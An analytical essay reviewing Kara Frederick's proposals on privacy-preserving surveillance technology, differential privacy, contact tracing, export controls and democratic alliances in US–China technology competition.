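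The two disputes differ because the FBI wanted to force Apple to do something, whereas Anthropic wanted to set conditions on how a customer used its product, and a government is normally free to buy elsewhere. Still, the Anthropic rulings support only part of Frederick's claim. The company could turn to independent courts, and one of them ruled in its favour. But the government penalised it for refusing, and the appeals court let the government impose the penalty. The threat of such a penalty may deter other companies from objecting.

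### Differential privacy and related methods

The third step of Frederick's plan, which she calls the "privacy solution", is to develop commercially viable, high-performing products whose engineers build in privacy protections early in the design. She thought companies had too little incentive to do this, so she wanted federal agencies to fund research. Her main technical examples are differential privacy, federated learning and encrypted domain name lookup.

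Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result of a computation. Let M be a computation that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D)∈S] ≤ e^ε·Pr[M(D′)∈S].

If ε is close to zero, the results are almost equally likely with or without a given person's true data, so an observer can learn very little about that person. A larger ε allows more accurate results but gives less protection.

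The simplest example is randomised response, a survey method for embarrassing questions. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully, and if it lands tails, they toss again and let the second toss decide whether they say yes or no. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says yes 75 per cent of the time, and someone whose true answer is no says yes 25 per cent of the time.

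Suppose that 1,000 people take part and the true rate is 30 per cent. On average, 225 of the 300 people whose true answer is yes will say yes, as will 175 of the other 700, for a total of 400. The researcher knows that random answers account for an average of 250 of these. The remaining 150 come from the half of the group who answered truthfully, so doubling that number gives 300 people, or 30 per cent. Chance will usually move the estimate by about 3 percentage points, and a larger survey reduces this error.

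No single response proves a person's true answer. A yes raises the probability that the true answer is yes from 30 to about 56 per cent, but the person can always say the coin determined the response. Either response is three times as likely from someone for whom it is true as from someone for whom it is false (75 per cent against 25), so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Repeating the question with new coin tosses weakens the protection because the values of ε add up. After ten rounds, the ratio can be as high as 3^10, or 59,049.

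*Democracy by Design* inaccurately describes differential privacy as withholding some personally identifiable information while sharing less personal data. That is closer to redaction, which is much weaker. If a hospital removes names from its records but leaves dates of birth and postcodes, someone can often identify the patients by matching those details to another list. Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the result, whatever other information they have.

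Frederick describes federated learning correctly. A server sends a model to many phones, and each phone trains it on its own data and sends back changes to the model instead of the data. The server combines the changes and repeats the process. A company can improve a predictive keyboard this way without collecting what people type. The changes can still reveal something about the data, so engineers often add differential privacy.

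Encrypted domain name lookup has the narrower purpose of hiding from the local network which websites a device looks up. A device needs a site's numerical address before it can open the site, and it traditionally sends the request for that address unencrypted. Encryption doesn't hide the request from the service that answers it.

### Contact tracing as a test case

In spring 2020, while Frederick was writing, Apple and Google designed the closest thing to a working "privacy solution", a system for COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. Each phone broadcasts random codes over Bluetooth, changes them every few minutes and stores the codes it receives from phones nearby. If a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, the phone uploads the keys to its own recent codes. Other phones download these keys and check them against the codes they have stored, so the health authority can warn people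 without learning who met whom.

Some governments preferred a centralised design, in which a server receives the list of contacts and works out whom to warn. Germany planned one but switched to a decentralised approach in late April 2020. France kept its central server and asked Apple to relax an iPhone privacy setting that interfered with its StopCovid app, but Apple refused. France's digital minister, Cédric O, insisted on a "sovereign European health solution". The government let the lower house of parliament vote on the app before its release.

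Decentralised apps could be useful. Wymant and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the one in England and Wales had prevented between about 284,000 and 594,000 infections by the end of 2020. Singapore used a centralised system, TraceTogether. Its government had promised to use the data only for contact tracing, but admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. With the Apple–Google design, the police would have had no central list of contacts to ask for.

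Frederick treats the French dispute as democracy at work because officials, companies and legislators argued in public. But Apple decided the technical question, and French voters had no power to remove the company. The decentralised design also spread for reasons that would rarely apply to other products. Apple and Google controlled the operating systems of nearly all smartphones and offered the design for free, and health authorities could warn people without knowing their names.

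### Who would buy it?

Police buy facial recognition to identify individuals, so they have no reason to choose a product that prevents it. Suppose a camera system searches a crowd for one suspect and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 searches when the suspect is absent. If its alarms had to satisfy differential privacy with ε = ln 3, it could raise a correct alarm in at most three of every 1,000 searches when the suspect was present, and no police force would buy it. A value of ε high enough to make the system useful would leave the suspect with almost no privacy.

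Federated learning doesn't solve this problem either. It protects the photographs developers use to train a model, but the finished model can still recognise faces. Several police forces could even use federated learning to build a better facial recognition system together without sharing their images.

A democratic version of facial recognition would need other safeguards, such as short watchlists, court approval, and immediate deletion of faces that do not match. London's Metropolitan Police deletes non-matching face data immediately. These limits are useful, but they depend on the operator. A foreign government that bought one of Frederick's "democratic models of surveillance technology" could change the settings and remove the safeguards.

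The best reply on Frederick's behalf is that much of the demand for surveillance technology can be met without identifying people. A city may want to know how many people use a bus route, and a health ministry may want to know where an infection is spreading. Both can learn this from aggregate data, and the US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect people's responses in the 2020 census. Greitens's finding that many buyers want to reduce crime only partly supports this reply, because police can map crime with aggregate statistics but need to identify suspects to arrest them.

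Frederick also argues that such products leave less data for a government to seize or combine, but this depends on how they work. In randomised response, only the respondent has the true answer. In the more common form of differential privacy, a central organisation keeps the real data and adds randomness only to what it publishes, so a government with access to its computers can still take the real data.

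A government can also order companies to collect data they would rather not have. *The Razor's Edge* notes that Russia requires some technology companies to install equipment that gives its agencies access to users' identifying information. Privacy-preserving products are therefore most useful to governments that accept legal limits but might later be tempted to exceed them, as Singapore's government was.

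## How would the reports use companies, export controls and allies to compete with China?

To deal with governments that reject legal limits, Frederick wanted Washington to warn American companies about the risks of working abroad, restrict sales that support abuses, and agree on common rules with other democracies.

### Why Frederick judges countries rather than companies

Systemic risk, in Frederick's reports, is the risk from a country's political and legal system, whatever a company intends. Even if a Chinese company wants to protect its users, Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires it to cooperate with state intelligence work. If officials ask for data, the company has no independent court to appeal to and no free press to expose the demand. Frederick concludes that a company with a clean record is still a risk, because the government could coerce it at any time.

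In her 2019 testimony, Frederick rejected "country-agnostic" approaches, which apply the same rules to every company wherever it is based. TikTok said it stored its data in the United States, but its parent company in Beijing was still subject to Chinese law.

Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, gave the same subcommittee a different view on 4 March 2020. In *Data Security and U.S.-China Tech Entanglement*, an article based on her testimony, Sacks (2020) agrees that Beijing can ultimately compel companies to hand over data, but points out that it does not always do so. Companies negotiate with local officials, who also need economic growth, and some companies refuse. The ride-hailing company Didi at first withheld data from police investigating the murder of passengers. Tencent and Alibaba refused to give their transaction data to a credit-reporting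 programme under the central bank.

Sacks wanted stricter limits on what all companies can collect and keep. Such limits would also help against hackers, who can steal data from American companies, as Chinese hackers did when they took the data of 145 million Americans from Equifax. She also warned that other countries might copy restrictions aimed at China. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, had proposed a ban on storing Americans' data in China, and a US official told her that Indian officials were citing his bill to justify keeping Indian data in India.

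The two agree on more than this suggests, since Frederick also wanted a privacy law for every company. They disagree about whether to add restrictions for particular countries, which depends on whether a government's powers matter more than how often it uses them. Sacks (2020) explains in *Addressing the Data Security Risks of US-China Technology Entanglement* that the main security concern is that Beijing could combine TikTok's data with other datasets to target Americans more precisely. A government could get a large dataset by compelling a company just once.

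Later events also support Frederick on this point. In September 2021 Huabei, a lending service run by Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, began sharing credit data with the central bank. Companies' resistance offers little protection if they give in when the state insists. But Sacks was right that country restrictions would not have stopped the Equifax theft.

Other witnesses argued for tougher limits than Sacks did. *Limits are Overdue in the US-China Technology Relationship* (Scissors, 2020), presented at the same hearing, argued that the basic choice was between American companies' earnings and the harm of supporting the Chinese Communist Party. Klein (2022) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the borderless internet was a noble aspiration but no longer a workable guide to policy. The government has since moved towards Frederick's position. Since April 2025, Justice Department rules have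 restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and five other countries.

### From import screening to a country scorecard

Frederick's list of warning signs changed as she found new uses for it. For screening imports in 2019, she listed five: weak legal and political institutions, the combining of data for political control, heavy investment in surveillance abroad, state subsidies, and exports to repressive governments. The September 2020 scorecard had six because she listed a national system for collecting citizens' data separately. In December she cut the list to four. She dropped subsidies and surveillance investment, folded the national system into the item on combining data, and added poor rankings in digital rights indexes.

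The December version suits its purpose better. Subsidies can help identify a supplier like Huawei, which might win a contract on price and then collect data, but they are of little use in judging whether a foreign government will misuse data it demands from an American company.

An endnote in the September CNAS report suggests a test case. India had asked WhatsApp to weaken its privacy protections so that officials could identify people who sent messages the government considered problematic. Frederick writes that the scorecard could help WhatsApp decide how to respond, but she does not work through the example. The facts about India elsewhere in her report give these results:

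| Indicator | Facts about India in the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combining data for political or social control | Proposed central facial recognition system, but no established political purpose | Unclear |
| National system for collecting data | Biometric database of 1.3 billion people; contact-tracing app compulsory for government workers | Mostly yes |
| Large increase in surveillance investment | Set to become one of the biggest camera markets | Yes |
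| State subsidies for private industry | None given | Unknown |
| Surveillance exports to repressive governments | None given | Unknown |
| Weak courts, press and legal recourse | At least 45 organisations protested about the app, and the government later promised to release its source code | Mostly no |

Frederick gives the indicators no weights and sets no threshold. India would be a high risk if two warning signs were enough, but not if four were required or if courts and the press mattered most. The indicators also leave out details of the request, such as whether officials would need a warrant and how many users would lose protection. The scorecard would give a clear warning about China, where companies have little need for one, but not about the swing states whose choices Frederick considered most important.

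In February 2021 India issued rules that require large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message. WhatsApp challenged them in the Delhi High Court that May, and in April 2024 its lawyer said the service would leave India if it had to break its encryption. The indicator on legal recourse was the most useful one because WhatsApp could sue the government, but the company could not use it to decide whether to obey if it lost.

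In December, Frederick proposed adding the indicators to two existing publications, the State Department's human rights reports and the Commerce Department's Country Commercial Guides, which advise exporters. Officials would consult technology companies every two years. She thought official guidance would also give companies a reason to cite when refusing a government's request.

This proposal was modest because the human rights reports already covered privacy and internet freedom, but the State Department has since scaled them back. A memo ordered editors to remove references to interference with privacy from the edition published in August 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025). A spokesperson defended the shorter reports as more readable and less repetitive, according to Axios' *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports* (2025). The cuts matter beyond business, since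 Congress has used the reports in decisions on foreign aid and they inform asylum cases, according to Freedom House.

In the new edition, the State Department also accused Brazil's courts of undermining internet freedom through their rulings, although independent courts lower a country's risk on Frederick's list. An official scorecard would have the same weakness, since a country's rating could change with the US administration.

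Frederick wanted the department's human rights bureau to keep its guidance on surveillance exports up to date. The bureau lost many staff in the July 2025 layoffs. A year later, officials had proposed human rights grants for right-wing causes, including $4.9 million to develop "civilizational self-confidence in Europe", according to *Afrikaner and Right-Wing European Groups Would Gain From Trump's New Human Rights Funding* (Barry-Jester and Lerner, 2026).

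### Export controls and sanctions

Frederick would punish abuses mainly through the Entity List and end-use controls. The Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply, and the Commerce Department often refuses one. An end-use control restricts a product based on what it will be used for, whoever buys it. She wanted both because each has a gap. A police force on the Entity List can buy servers through a trading company that is not on it. An end-use control would cover that sale, but only if the exporter knew, or should have known, where the servers were going.

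She took the end-use proposal from *Rising to the China Challenge*, a CNAS report of December 2019. It would restrict sales to China for surveillance and human rights abuses, and would also cover key products that American companies and their subsidiaries make abroad. Frederick adds three further measures:

- sanctions under the Magnitsky Act, which can freeze the assets of people responsible for abuses
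- emergency powers that let the president ban foreign apps
- reviews of foreign investment in American companies

The National Security Council would coordinate all of these. Universities would refuse partners on the Entity List and set up boards to review the human rights risks of joint research.

Frederick acknowledges that restrictions could backfire if less scrupulous foreign competitors take over the market or authoritarian countries develop their own technology. She expects the resulting products to have weaker privacy and security and to spread to other undemocratic governments. She argues that American companies should not contribute to abuses in any case, and that the United States should offer attractive alternatives. The first point is a good moral argument, but the second depends on police buying privacy-preserving products, which they have little reason to do.

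Export controls can have limited practical effect. The Commerce Department put the Chinese camera maker Hikvision on the Entity List in October 2019, along with 27 other Chinese organisations, over abuses in Xinjiang. Hikvision's revenue still grew from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. The restrictions did not make surveillance cameras scarce, though Hikvision might have grown faster without them.

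The State Department's guidance on surveillance exports also predates *Democracy by Design*. The department published a draft in September 2019, which Frederick cited in the Senate, and the final version on 30 September 2020. It recommends that exporters check whether a foreign government might misuse their products. Frederick wanted to make these voluntary checks mandatory.

Policy under President Biden moved toward Frederick's recommendations, although there is no public evidence that her reports caused the change. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware company NSO Group on the Entity List. A month later the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced a joint initiative on export controls and human rights. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed new controls on facial recognition systems and on sales to some foreign police and security services,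 which was the closest match to Frederick's plan. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rules. In December 2025, under President Trump, the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, the maker of the Predator spyware.

### Allies and technical standards

Frederick wanted the State Department to gather democratic allies to write principles for government surveillance. Her model was the D10, a group Britain had proposed of the G7, Australia, India and South Korea, which was originally meant to reduce reliance on Chinese 5G equipment. The United States would then promote the principles to swing states through the Open Government Partnership, a voluntary organisation whose members publish plans for more transparent government and accept independent reviews of their progress.

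India would help write the principles as a member of the D10, but it is also one of the swing states they are meant to influence. The Open Government Partnership could not influence India, which left on the eve of the organisation's first big meeting in July 2011. *India Withdraws From Open Government Partnership* (McIntosh, 2011) cites sources who said the outside reviews were a key reason. Hungary resigned in December 2016, as *Seven Nations to Join OGP; Hungary Quits Under Duress* (2016) reports. Turkey's participation ended in September 2017 after it repeatedly failed to deliver an action plan, according to the Open Government Partnership (2017).

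That left Brazil, Indonesia and the Philippines, the three swing states Frederick names in this proposal. All three were still members in April 2024, according to the Open Government Partnership's *OGP Status Dashboard* (2024). But membership does not ensure much reform. Only 18 per cent of commitments are highly ambitious on average, according to the Open Government Partnership's *OGP Annual Report* (2026). Frederick had wanted surveillance at the top of the agenda, but the same report lists public participation, anti-corruption and inclusion as the most popular subjects in 2025.

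The United States left the Open Government Partnership on 15 January 2026, three months after Brazil took over as co-chair. In the withdrawal letter, the General Services Administration (2026) objected to outside bodies judging the US government, much as India had. It also complained of "divisive ideological agendas" and said many members showed little commitment to democracy. The Partnership replied that membership creates no legal obligations. Nextgov's *US withdraws from the Open Government Partnership* (2026) notes that the United States had already withdrawn from 66 other international organisations.

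The Freedom Online Coalition, one of the 66, was the group of governments that had come closest to carrying out Frederick's idea. In March 2023, at the time of Biden's second Summit for Democracy, it published principles for governments' use of surveillance technology. None of Frederick's five main swing states belonged to it. Biden had already promised a summit during his election campaign, so the idea did not originate in her reports. The D10 never became a permanent body, though Britain invited its three non-G7 members to the G7 summit in 2021.

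Frederick also wanted the Commerce Department to publish a plan for surveillance standards, with minimum requirements for proposals to international bodies. Most of the committees she lists belong to ISO and the IEC, and none belong to the ITU, where China had proposed its surveillance standards.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the United States sign agreements under which foreign police can request data directly from American companies. Frederick also wanted more of these agreements with governments that respect privacy and due process. The agreement with Britain, an allied democracy with independent courts, took effect in 2022. In early 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that the British government had made a demand much like India's, secretly ordering Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for backups.

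### The wider debate about competition with China

While Frederick was writing, other CNAS researchers were developing a broader plan for competing with China in technology. She took her proposals on export controls and standards from *Rising to the China Challenge*. *Common Code*, which CNAS published in October 2020, proposed an alliance of democracies to coordinate technology policy. Frederick concentrated on human rights and what companies should do.

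China was also trying to shape international rules. On 8 September 2020, five days after CNAS published *The Razor's Edge*, China's foreign minister announced a Global Data Security Initiative. China asked governments not to conduct mass surveillance of other countries and to respect each other's control over data. It also asked companies not to build back doors into their products. These rules would restrain foreign spying but not governments' surveillance of their own citizens, which was Frederick's main concern.

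Some American analysts thought it was too simple to describe the competition as one between democracies and autocracies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, points out in *Promote and Build* (2020) that democratic countries also export these tools to authoritarian ones. Its experts considered democracies' own use of authoritarian methods the most serious long-term threat, because only democracies can stop digital authoritarianism. They also warned that acting against Chinese companies one at a time could harm American innovation without solving the problem.

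Evidence about American suppliers has since become stronger. In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported, based on leaked and internal documents, that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. In the 2010s, IBM's agents in China sold its i2 analysis software to police in Xinjiang. Landasoft, a former IBM partner, copied the software and used it to build a predictive policing platform there. IBM said it had ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014. In October 2025 the AP reported that US administrations of both parties had allowed such sales and sometimes helped with them.

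The Landasoft case supports both sides of the argument over export controls. It shows that American technology can contribute directly to repression, which is a reason to restrict it. But a ban on new sales could not stop Landasoft from using software it had already copied.

Critics also fear that competition with China will become an excuse for weak regulation at home, and Guthrie's defence of the SECURE Data Act gives them some support. Frederick's defenders can reply that she drew the opposite conclusion about privacy law, and that her proposed export controls target American companies. They can also point to the political bias that Beraja and colleagues found in China's exports of surveillance AI but not in America's.

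Frederick began to turn against the big technology companies well before her 2024 testimony. In December 2020 she still called American technology companies the "new prime movers in the fight against digital repression". She asked them to resist foreign data laws and agree on norms for releasing risky technology, citing OpenAI's gradual release of its language model GPT-2 as an example. In February 2022, at the Heritage Foundation, she published *Combating Big Tech's Totalitarianism*, which argued that the largest platforms suppressed conservative speech and worked too closely with government. She wanted Congress to reduce their legal immunity for decisions about users' posts.

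The complaints about speech had little to do with surveillance abroad. But the Associated Press's findings also count against Frederick's earlier reliance on voluntary norms, because companies kept selling to the Chinese police while the law allowed it.
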